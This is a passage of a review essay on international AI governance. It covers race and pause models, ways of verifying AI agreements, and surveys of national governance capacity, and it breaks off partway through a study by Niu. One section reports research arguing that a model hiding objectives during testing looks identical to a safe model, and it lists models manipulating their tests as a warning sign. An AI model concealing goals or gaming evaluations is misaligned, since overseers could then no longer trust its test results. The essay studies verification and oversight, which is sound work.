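The analogy between companies and states fails for enforcement, because no regulator has authority over the United States and China. Askell and colleagues point out that consumers, courts and regulators can all make it more expensive for a company to neglect safety. They compare two American schemes of industry self-regulation, the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme higher, possibly because a government regulator can monitor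 it and impose meaningful penalties.

Askell and colleagues think that single-round games make cooperation look harder than it is. Companies that interact repeatedly can reward good behaviour and retaliate against bad, and trust can lead to more trust. The same is true of governments, as Keohane argued. However, Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single-round game, which would weaken this basis for cooperation.

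### Races that trade safety for speed

In the games described so far, learning more about a rival's conduct can only help. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that learning about a rival's *capabilities* can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

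A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its *enmity* if another team succeeds. Enmity of 0 means the team doesn't care who wins, while enmity of 1 means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues solve for the equilibrium under different assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams when the maximum capability is 1.5.

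| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, are cautious because they can't tell whether cutting corners would decide whether they win. If capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only when its opponent is also weak. Secrecy is therefore slightly safer than openness when enmity is high, though openness can be safer when enmity is lower. More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 70 to 75 percent regardless of what the teams know.

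Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations to reduce enmity, but enmity is different from distrust. A government could believe all its rival's promises about safety and still dread the rival's victory. Better relations might reduce both, but an arrangement that only made promises more believable would leave the motive for racing in place.

In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) accounts for luck in research by adding a parameter for how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.2 on the paper's scale wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88 percent of the time when it is 10.

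Accounting for luck largely reverses the warning about openness. In a simulation with high enmity, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that level, public information is safer, mainly because a state that learns it is far behind has less reason to take risks. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but a government is unlikely to know nothing about its own AI programme.

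Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but the Soviet Union didn't reveal how many it had. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961, when the Americans learned how many missiles the Soviet Union had, they had 40 and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the United States had produced more than 1,000.

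The space race shows the opposite danger. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden and set off no race with its rivals. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since a historian could choose other cases and explain these differently.

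Decisiveness can also change during a race. Before about 1940, American, German and Soviet physicists published important results on nuclear fission. As scientists became more certain that a bomb was possible and of how long it would take to build, they became more secretive and worked faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments will tend to see a race as decisive when they expect rapid and predictable progress. If governments now think of AI that way, openness about capabilities may be more dangerous than it was a few years ago.

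An inspector who checks whether a rival is keeping an agreement may also learn how advanced the rival's models are. That could be reassuring while the agreement lasts, but if it collapses, two states that have just learned they are nearly level may race harder. Checking compliance without revealing capabilities would be safer, if researchers can find ways to do it.

The models differ on how many countries need to be careful. In the basic model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's safety also matters, both states become less careful because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, which is the public-good problem again. This version probably describes AI better, since the country in second place also builds and releases systems. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, are more optimistic about some laggards.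 In their model, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology before it catches up if its capability is low or its hostility is only moderate, but this gives little reassurance about a rival that is both capable and hostile.

### How long monitoring can sustain a pause

The race models do not include agreements, and the simple game of restraint leaves out timing. In practice, a government's temptation to cheat depends on how far it could get before the other side responded. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the stability of an AI agreement as depending on how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning.

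*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines these elements in a model of a pause in frontier AI development, with a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower continued, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. It would take longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

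In a mutual pause, neither country advances, so the gap between them stays the same. But both continue to acquire compute, the chips and data centres that AI research runs on, and Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months. The later the follower broke the pause, the more compute it would have and the faster it would catch up. Catching up would take 12 months if it broke the pause at the start, 8.6 months if it did so after one year, and 5.7 months after two.

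The *response window* is the time a country has to discover a secret advance and act on it. For the leader, this is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In the baseline, the leader can restart immediately, so its response window equals the follower's catch-up time.

Gan then gives each country payoffs of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 1.0 for mutual racing, and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. As in the game where a dash is worth 5, without monitoring each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it resumes racing and the cheater gets only 1.0. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. This deters a government that weighs expected payoffs,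 but one that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

As the response window shrinks, monitoring has to work faster, which costs more. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher under mutual restraint than under mutual racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
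| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, and after that the two countries can't support voluntary cooperation. The gap between them is still the same as on the first day, so no change is visible.

The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and both sides verify this, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause is so nearly over that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is never supportable.

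These results are discouraging for long pauses. Gan discusses Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. This five-year pause is more than three times as long as the baseline allows, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, terms that tighten over time, or limits on the growth of compute.

Closer rivals have even less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but remained six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement could then begin at half the baseline cost of monitoring, but not at the full cost. In the baseline, the follower does as much research of its own as a country with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. The estimates in The Korea Times put China's total compute at about a fifth of America's. National totals don't show how much compute goes to frontier research, but they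 suggest that the baseline may overstate the time available.

The model depends on trust even though countries comply out of self-interest, because its equilibrium assumes that each country expects the other to comply. At the minimum spending on monitoring that deters cheating, a government gains nothing by restraint even if it is certain that the other will comply, so any doubt would lead it to race. Spending more on monitoring would let a government comply despite some doubt, but it uses up the gains from cooperation.

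Putting the trust probability p back into Gan's payoffs shows how confident each country must be that the other will show restraint. With the best compromise between cost and protection, each must put that probability at about 72 percent or more at the start of the pause, and at about 98 percent or more by month 18. On these numbers, monitoring reduces the need for trust early on, but the need grows as the response window closes.

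The exact figures deserve little confidence, as Gan largely acknowledges. The values that the model assigns to governments for survival and control are not based on evidence. The model assumes that monitoring produces no false alarms, and it counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets that inspections might expose. It also assumes a 12-month response window for the follower. Finally, it treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, although in the baseline a leader that waited out the whole 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first.

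Too much danger can limit cooperation, and so can too little. The paper's simulated race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, much worse than the risks that the governments in the game perceive. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to restart it is not credible until safety research has continued for 6.1 months. Cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. When the underlying technology is much safer, cooperation is worth less, and the countries would pay for monitoring for only a few days. The mechanism is therefore a better guide than the dates to whether real governments could sustain a pause.

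Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's game even under favourable assumptions. Cheaper monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each government still has to expect the other to cooperate. The kind of reassurance Kydd describes could help them reach the better outcome.

### Where domestic capacity would fit

All these models treat each country as a single decision-maker whose laboratories stop once it chooses restraint. Gan notes that the agreement game doesn't work out how governments and their domestic laboratories would behave together. The models therefore have almost no direct bearing on the capacity claim, but capacity can be added to the simple game.

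In the earlier calculation for the credibility claim, B had a 45 percent chance of complying because it was probably sincere but had weak enforcement. If A treats a company's violation like a decision by B to race, then p is 0.45. When a dash is worth 5, A will restrain itself only if it has at least a 63 percent chance of detecting violations in time. If B's enforcement were certain to work, p would rise to 0.9 and A would need only a 38 percent chance of detection. A would therefore need much less monitoring if B had a strong regulator.

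Weak enforcement in A, by contrast, gives B a reason to expect that A's companies will race, and so to race itself. A's own best choice doesn't change, because if A tries to restrain its companies and fails half the time, it races half the time, but trying is still better than not trying whenever restraint was the better choice to begin with.

Weak enforcement also makes it harder to respond well. In Gan's model, a government restarts as soon as it discovers the other's secret advance. If a company had acted without its government's permission, that response would end an agreement both governments wanted to keep. The injured government could investigate first, as the United States did over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but a government that had cheated deliberately would also blame a company and ask for time. Investigating uses up part of the response window. In the baseline, a one-month delay before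 restarting moves the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9.

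## Studies of verification as a replacement for trust

In the formal models, the modeller picks the probability of catching a cheat. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tried to work out whether governments could achieve a useful probability for AI in practice. Their work bears directly on the trust claim, because rivals that can check on each other well enough may not need to trust each other at all.

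### A pact without trust

Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, makes this case for the United States and China. The two governments are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military use. But neither would benefit from an AI system that copies itself, escapes oversight or helps someone cause a biological catastrophe, so Wagman would begin with such dangers.

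The two governments would agree in advance on a list of warning signs, and on which development steps each would slow or pause when the signs appeared, rather than set a general speed limit for AI. Wagman's examples include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, and unusual increases in the use of computing power. The slowdown or pause has to begin before a dangerous capability exists, because afterwards may be too late. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Compliance is still the better choice if cheating carries a high enough risk of discovery and serious enough consequences. In Gan's model, a fairly modest chance of discovery was enough.

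Some of these warning signs are much easier for outsiders to see than others. A surge in computing leaves traces in chip orders and electricity use, but only the company knows how much of its research is done by AI, unless it lets inspectors in. Terms like "rapid" and "unusual" also need numerical definitions. Otherwise the two governments will have the kind of dispute over vague terms that Chayes and Chayes found behind many treaty violations.

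Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, had already described how the penalties might work, using financial regulation as the model. Panels of experts from governments and companies would assess whether states and companies met agreed criteria. Those that did would gain market access and cooperation, while the rest would face rising costs. Wagman argues that this approach changed behaviour in finance without decades of treaty ratification. The approach may work poorly on the two countries that dominate AI computing. Few countries can do without access to foreign banks, but it isn't obvious what a coalition could withhold from these two.

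A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review likewise calls trust unrealistic but mutual visibility achievable. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* instead recommends starting with regular exchanges about assessing and reducing the risks of AI models, and leaving red lines and limits on releases until confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. The disagreement is mainly about whether governments that distrust each other would ever open their data centres far enough for checks to work, which depends on what the checks require.

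### What inspectors would look at

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. They adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, collected more than 20 verification methods, and looked for weaknesses in each. They also interviewed 18 experts in fields such as hardware security, machine learning and international relations, partly to find errors in their own work.

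Under this design, every organisation with a large stock of chips would confidentially declare what it owns and how it uses it. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- That work complies with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large data centres are missing from the declarations.

If all four points hold, no large-scale work can have broken the rules. A government that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one and will choose the easiest, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. If three independent checks each have a 40 percent chance of exposing a false declaration, together they have a 78 percent chance. But if only one of them covers hidden data centres, the government will hide a data centre, and the chance of catching it remains 40 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore propose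 six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four points on its own.

Several of the layers depend on technology that nobody has finished developing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines what governments could do without it. Governments would declare their data centres and list the chips in each. Inspectors would visit to check that a random sample of the chips was there, and install cameras to detect whether any were moved. New chips would be easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

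Chips might eventually report their own location by measuring how long signals take to travel between them and servers around the world. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected a secure version to be at least two years away. Inspectors could check chip locations immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace missing technology like this.

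Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are being used for. To find out, inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work, using a data centre that both sides consider secure. Another option is to restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but can't take part efficiently in a large training run. Restricting connections in this way would probably need only minor changes to existing technology.

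The table lists the main checks, with their readiness as the two studies described it in 2024 and 2025.

| Check | What inspectors examine | What it could show | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections and a chip registry | Data centres, chip factories and ownership records | Where the chips are | Feasible with existing technology, given access |
| Security features inside chips | Records that the chips produce of their own work | Which code and data produced a model | Basic versions exist, but are probably not secure enough against a state |
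| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Not in the strongest form, which needs redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors, with reruns of declared work | Physical measurements and repeated calculations | Whether declared work accounts for all the activity | No, because some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Any type of violation | Nearly ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |
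| Staff interviews | Employees' answers, and inconsistencies between them | Any type of violation | Well established elsewhere, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | Any type of violation, even without the other side's consent | Yes, but other countries find the results hard to confirm |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, although the vast majority of methods require years of research first. Their conclusion about near-term verification depends on assuming great political will, like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but worldwide. Baker and colleagues similarly thought in July 2025 that measures involving staff could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably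 get around hardware checks until researchers had made substantial progress.

The measures involving staff are effective because large projects have many witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. But a government could limit how many people know about a violation, and as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will be able to notice one.

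Neither study tested a complete system. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. This is encouraging, but a rival government would put far more effort into finding difficulties than a research team can.

### Rules that are harder to check

Much AI research doesn't need the buildings full of chips that large training runs do, and a pause that limited only chips would weaken as researchers learned to do more with fewer of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have therefore proposed an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check the research restrictions.

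Scher cites an analysis of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. The task isn't hopeless, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and anyone trying to advance the frontier would eventually need a larger and more visible set of chips. There are also few relevant researchers, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. But Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research by the time any agreement takes effect, and AI systems are much easier to copy and hide than scientists.

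Many of Scher's 28 candidate checks focus on people and organisations, and several have precedents. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has awarded more than $2 billion since 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which can't refuse. No member has ever demanded one, which suggests that governments find it easier to agree to strong treaty powers than to use them.

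Scher guesses that making this kind of research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. The estimate is speculative, as Scher acknowledges, and it assumes that governments would enforce the law. It concerns deterrence, which could be strong even where detection is poor.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws increasingly call for evidence that behavioural tests of finished models can't supply, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Testers see only what a model does, so a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as one that never had it.

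Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If models with hidden objectives pass the tests as often as other models do, a pass leaves the estimate at 10 percent, no matter how many tests the inspector runs. If the tests catch half of the models with hidden objectives, a pass lowers the estimate to about 5 percent.

Tests are much better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the capability, and Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for such claims and for narrow ones about bias or robustness. To check for hidden objectives, inspectors would have to look inside the model. In one experiment Seth and Sankarapu cite, a simple statistical tool that reads a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.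 But the researchers could see the model's internal workings, which outside inspectors usually can't. Seth and Sankarapu also don't think such methods are mature enough to settle the question alone.

This creates a problem for Wagman's pact. A model's clumsy attempts to manipulate its tests would give inspectors their warning sign, but they would mistake a successful attempt for good behaviour. Governments could more easily check a limit on the size of a training run, but size is only a rough proxy for the danger they fear. Baker and colleagues caution that a country could obey a technical rule perfectly while the danger remained.

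### When checks reveal too much

A country might reject even a reliable inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that enough transparency to assure one side can endanger the other. An inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also learn where the inspected country is vulnerable.

Openness can be pictured as a scale from 0 to 10. If country A won't believe that country B is complying unless B opens up to at least 6, but B feels safe only up to 4, they can't reach an agreement, however much both want one. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because conflicts like this are so common.

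Such conflicts could easily arise over AI. A list of data centres could also serve as a list of military targets, and inspectors could learn details of a site's security. Baker and colleagues think the first risk is manageable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They worry more about the theft of models and code.

Their main answer is technology that lets one side test the other's model without either seeing the other's secrets. Both sides approve the test program in advance, and it outputs only a small result, such as a pass or fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. If it worked well enough, country A might get its assurance at an openness of 3 instead of 6, and the two countries could agree. It would also keep inspectors from learning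 how advanced a rival is, since that knowledge can be dangerous according to the race models. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could withstand an attack by a capable state.

Verification can replace A's trust in B's compliance only if B trusts A, or the technology, enough to allow it. How much B will reveal depends partly on what it expects A to do with the information, so B can reveal more if it believes A will respect the terms of the inspection.

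### Who has to be capable

Verification also replaces much of the need for trust with a need for governance capacity. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, before governments could rely on chips to report their own use, they would have to agree on a secure design, oversee the factories and keep a registry of chips, data centres and chip plants, probably through a new international body.

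Some of the design work is meant to make trust unnecessary. Two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would shut down if their outputs differed. A government would then need to trust only its own bloc's processor, although both blocs would still have to accept the enclosure that protects the processors. Inspectors would also test a random sample of the finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand and could always recognise a compromised device, they would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices and a 95 percent chance of detecting a batch of 3,000. However, few governments employ people who can take apart an advanced chip and confirm that it matches its design.

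The country under inspection needs capacity as well. Private companies own many of the data centres, so a government that promises access must have the legal power to open them and officials who can tell whether a company's declaration is complete. Baker and colleagues suggest that when a company breaks the rules, inspectors could judge its government's involvement by whether the government reported the violation. This is reasonable if the state has a competent regulator, but a government that failed to notice the violation would wrongly appear to be involved. Weak enforcement at home would then damage a country's credibility abroad, as the credibility claim predicts.

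Strong states create a different difficulty, because a whistleblower programme is worth little if the security services can silence the staff.

These demands fall mainly on the countries that host or manufacture large numbers of AI chips. Other countries could rely on the leading powers to watch each other. Baker and colleagues give the example of a country with weak intelligence services, which might depend on the United States and China to check on each other because each has its own reasons to do so. This supports the capacity claim for only a handful of countries. The support is also theoretical, because it comes from what designers think an agreement would require, and no government has yet had to meet those requirements.

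### Reassurance and low-risk research

While verification remains immature, governments could still try to make each other less afraid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might do this if it seemed likely to develop very powerful AI well before anyone else. They worry that a frightened rival might otherwise attack first. They define restraint as a commitment not to use such AI to threaten another country's survival, which a government could make without slowing AI development.

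The rival's fear depends on several uncertainties. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give one country overwhelming power, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get there first, and a 40 percent chance that Washington would then use that power to destroy its rivals' independence. The combined risk is 10 percent. If American reassurance cut the 40 percent to 20, the combined risk would fall to 5 percent, which might be low enough to make a preventive war unattractive. Reassurance can therefore be useful even if it only partly convinces the rival.

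The most familiar signal is a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Patell and Guest also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models behave. They see two reasons why such signals might fail. Overwhelming power could be worth far more to a government than its reputation, so an aggressive government could make the promise and wait until it had the power to break it. Intentions also change, and a president's sincere promise is weak evidence of what the next president would do, or of how the same president would behave once nobody could resist.

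Both problems also weaken the costly signals that Kydd modelled. Patell and Guest therefore want the United States to take steps that would make the abuse difficult or impossible, but some of the measures that might work best depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They conclude that credible restraint is hard to achieve if everyone is certain that the United States will gain such power, but that its rivals would probably be uncertain, which makes credible restraint more feasible.

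Rivals can also start with joint work that would do little damage if one of them acted in bad faith. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent nuclear weapons from being detonated without authorisation. Avoiding an accident in either country made both safer, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

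*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar opportunities in AI. It assesses four areas of work for the risk that cooperation would advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

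| Area | Main concerns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Research on verification methods | It may reveal details of each side's hardware, and a partner could plant a hidden flaw | Less challenging |
| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Governments may push for standards that favour them | Less challenging |
| Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster | A partner could misuse it or tamper with it | More challenging |
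| Methods for evaluating models | Ways of drawing out a model's full abilities could help a rival, and some tests involve secrets | More challenging |

The verdicts are expert judgements that compare risks but not benefits. Dennis, Clare and colleagues found strong benefits from international work on evaluations, so one of the most useful areas for cooperation may also be one of the harder ones for rivals. The difficulty depends largely on what is being tested. Two governments could jointly study how often models produce false or biased content without revealing much, but a joint test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks might reveal a great deal.

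Joint research on verification is especially useful to governments that distrust each other, because each is more likely to accept a method it helped develop. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when they worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons in their Joint Verification Experiment, and the work helped them make progress on arms control agreements.

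## Country comparisons of governance capacity and safety outcomes

Checking whether countries comply with an AI agreement would take capable governments. Two surveys from 2026 give an idea of how many governments have the rules and institutions for this. Little research directly addresses whether countries with more of this capacity are safer, so some of the more useful evidence comes from outside AI.

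### How much capacity exists

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is the broader of the two surveys and covers 24 countries, including the United States and China. It uses public documents up to 31 August 2026 to check 130 yes-or-no facts about each country, such as whether the law requires anyone to report AI incidents. It groups these facts into 22 indicators across six dimensions and places each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. It describes countries in the top two tiers on an indicator as having "relatively stable arrangements".

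| Dimension | Ratings in the top two tiers | Most common strength | Least common strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources for governance and oversight of the government's own AI (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Continuous monitoring of risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Joining international mechanisms (14) | Sharing risk information and holding joint exercises (7) |
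| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and independent checks (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controlling deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Rules for data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Countries tend to do best where the requirements are easiest to meet. To get one of the top two ratings on standards, a country must belong to the relevant international committee, have national AI standards (which it may copy word for word from international ones), and have one further arrangement, such as a published work plan. A top-two rating on controlling deployment requires, among other conditions, that a country's authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since the start of 2024. Only five countries met all the conditions for this rating.

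The deployment indicator is close to measuring enforcement in the sense used in the capacity claim, but it could mislead. A regulator whose rules companies obey may have nothing to suspend, and would then score lower than one that let a dangerous product onto the market and withdrew it later.

Fourteen countries have stable arrangements for joining international mechanisms, but only seven have them for sharing risk information and holding joint exercises. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A country can earn a high rating for participation by attending United Nations meetings, joining the standards committee and hosting a conference. To earn a high rating for sharing, it must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and either signed an information-sharing agreement or issued a joint warning with a foreign agency. A country that exchanges warnings with its allies every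 week but has never joined such an exercise would not get a high rating.

Even so, the gap is probably real, since attending a summit is much easier than telling another government about a failure. It could reflect a lack of trust, because an incident report may expose a country's weak points. But it could equally reflect a lack of capacity, because a government can't share reports it never receives, and only six of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for reporting incidents at home.

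The 13 high-income countries are ahead overall. The eight upper-middle-income countries are well behind them, at about the same level as the three poorer countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and India. This is only weak evidence that capacity costs money. With three countries in the poorest group, one well-prepared member could raise the group's results considerably, and rich countries may publish more of what they do. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that public disclosure varies between countries and that failing to find a document doesn't prove that the arrangement is missing. It also notes that countries with similar overall readiness often have quite different strengths.

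Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led both this work and the 2025 report that introduced the barrel metaphor. The writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the conference's staff, and the contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. The group publishes no overall score for any country and warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking or a judgement of a country's governance capacity. That caution is reasonable because the results depend heavily on the scoring rules. Withholding an overall score also spares the Chinese-led group from ranking China above or below the United States. Anyone comparing capacity with safety would first have to construct their own overall score.

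### Testing bodies without the power to act

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that have influence over AI but no frontier developer of their own. The European Union counts as one of the twenty, and thirteen of the others also appear in the World Internet Conference's sample. The team searched 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing AI, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions, 22 percent of them in binding law. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

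Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI. Only the European Union's AI Office can act on what it finds, and no jurisdiction requires its body to watch for breaches of prohibitions. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards work, but it has no statutory mandate and relies on companies to submit their models. If it found a dangerous capability, it could publish the result and advise ministers, but it couldn't make the company change the model.

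Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those are safety institutes with no enforcement powers. Nearly four in five of the 144, including ministries, financial supervisors and data protection authorities, existed before they took on any AI work.

A count of binding laws underestimates how much control some governments have through older institutions, so relying on these institutions is not necessarily a weakness. Nearly half of the 144 institutions have enforcement powers, and the companies they supervise are used to obeying them. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance on AI that is not formally law, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

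An existing regulator can usually oversee only the companies it already supervises, and only for its existing purposes. A financial supervisor can question a bank about its chatbot, but it has no authority over the developer of the underlying model. Reporting rules have similar gaps. Even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

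The gaps are largest in the rules for developers. Of 136 provisions on testing, six are in binding law, and only two of those require the company that built a model to evaluate it, one in the European Union and one in South Korea. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow or require self-assessment. Outside the European Union, no binding rule now in force requires developers to report serious incidents.

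Prohibitions have a similar problem, since 56 percent of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues recorded don't specify who would detect a breach. Absolute bans do worse than average, with 27 of 39 specifying no way to detect one. Legislators often put such bans in criminal law or ethical charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing. Conditional bans more often belong to a regulatory system that already has inspectors.

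Given these findings, many of these countries need something different from what the capacity claim implies. Those with a testing institute already have some experts, but they mainly lack a law that gives someone the power to act on the experts' findings. Passing one would probably cost far less than building an institute, so money may not be the main obstacle. Some governments hold back deliberately, which is a matter of political will rather than capacity. An expert on Canada, which has an institute, attributed the country's preference for sector-by-sector rules to the priority it gives to commercialising AI.

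The mapping records which powers a body has on paper, but not whether it has the staff, budget or skills to use them. The categories come partly from European Union law, which partly explains the European Union's good results. Schwab and colleagues selected the jurisdictions to cover a wide range, so the proportions don't apply to the world as a whole. They also left out the United States and China, whose governance capacity matters most for the training of frontier models. Both surveys exclude military AI.

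The two surveys show that many governments have rules and institutions, but few have demonstrated that they can enforce those rules against AI developers. Neither survey measures harm, so they can't show whether countries with more governance capacity are safer.

### Why fewer recorded incidents may not mean fewer failures

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) is one of the few attempts to relate state capacity to AI failures. It covers ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measures administrative capacity with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates the range and sophistication of a government's digital services from 0 to 1. Data on failures come from the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly documented cases, largely from the press.

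Niu's method compares each country with itself over time, so lasting national differences, such as legal traditions, don't distort the result. It also accounts for a general trend across the years and relates each year's incidents to the previous year's index score.

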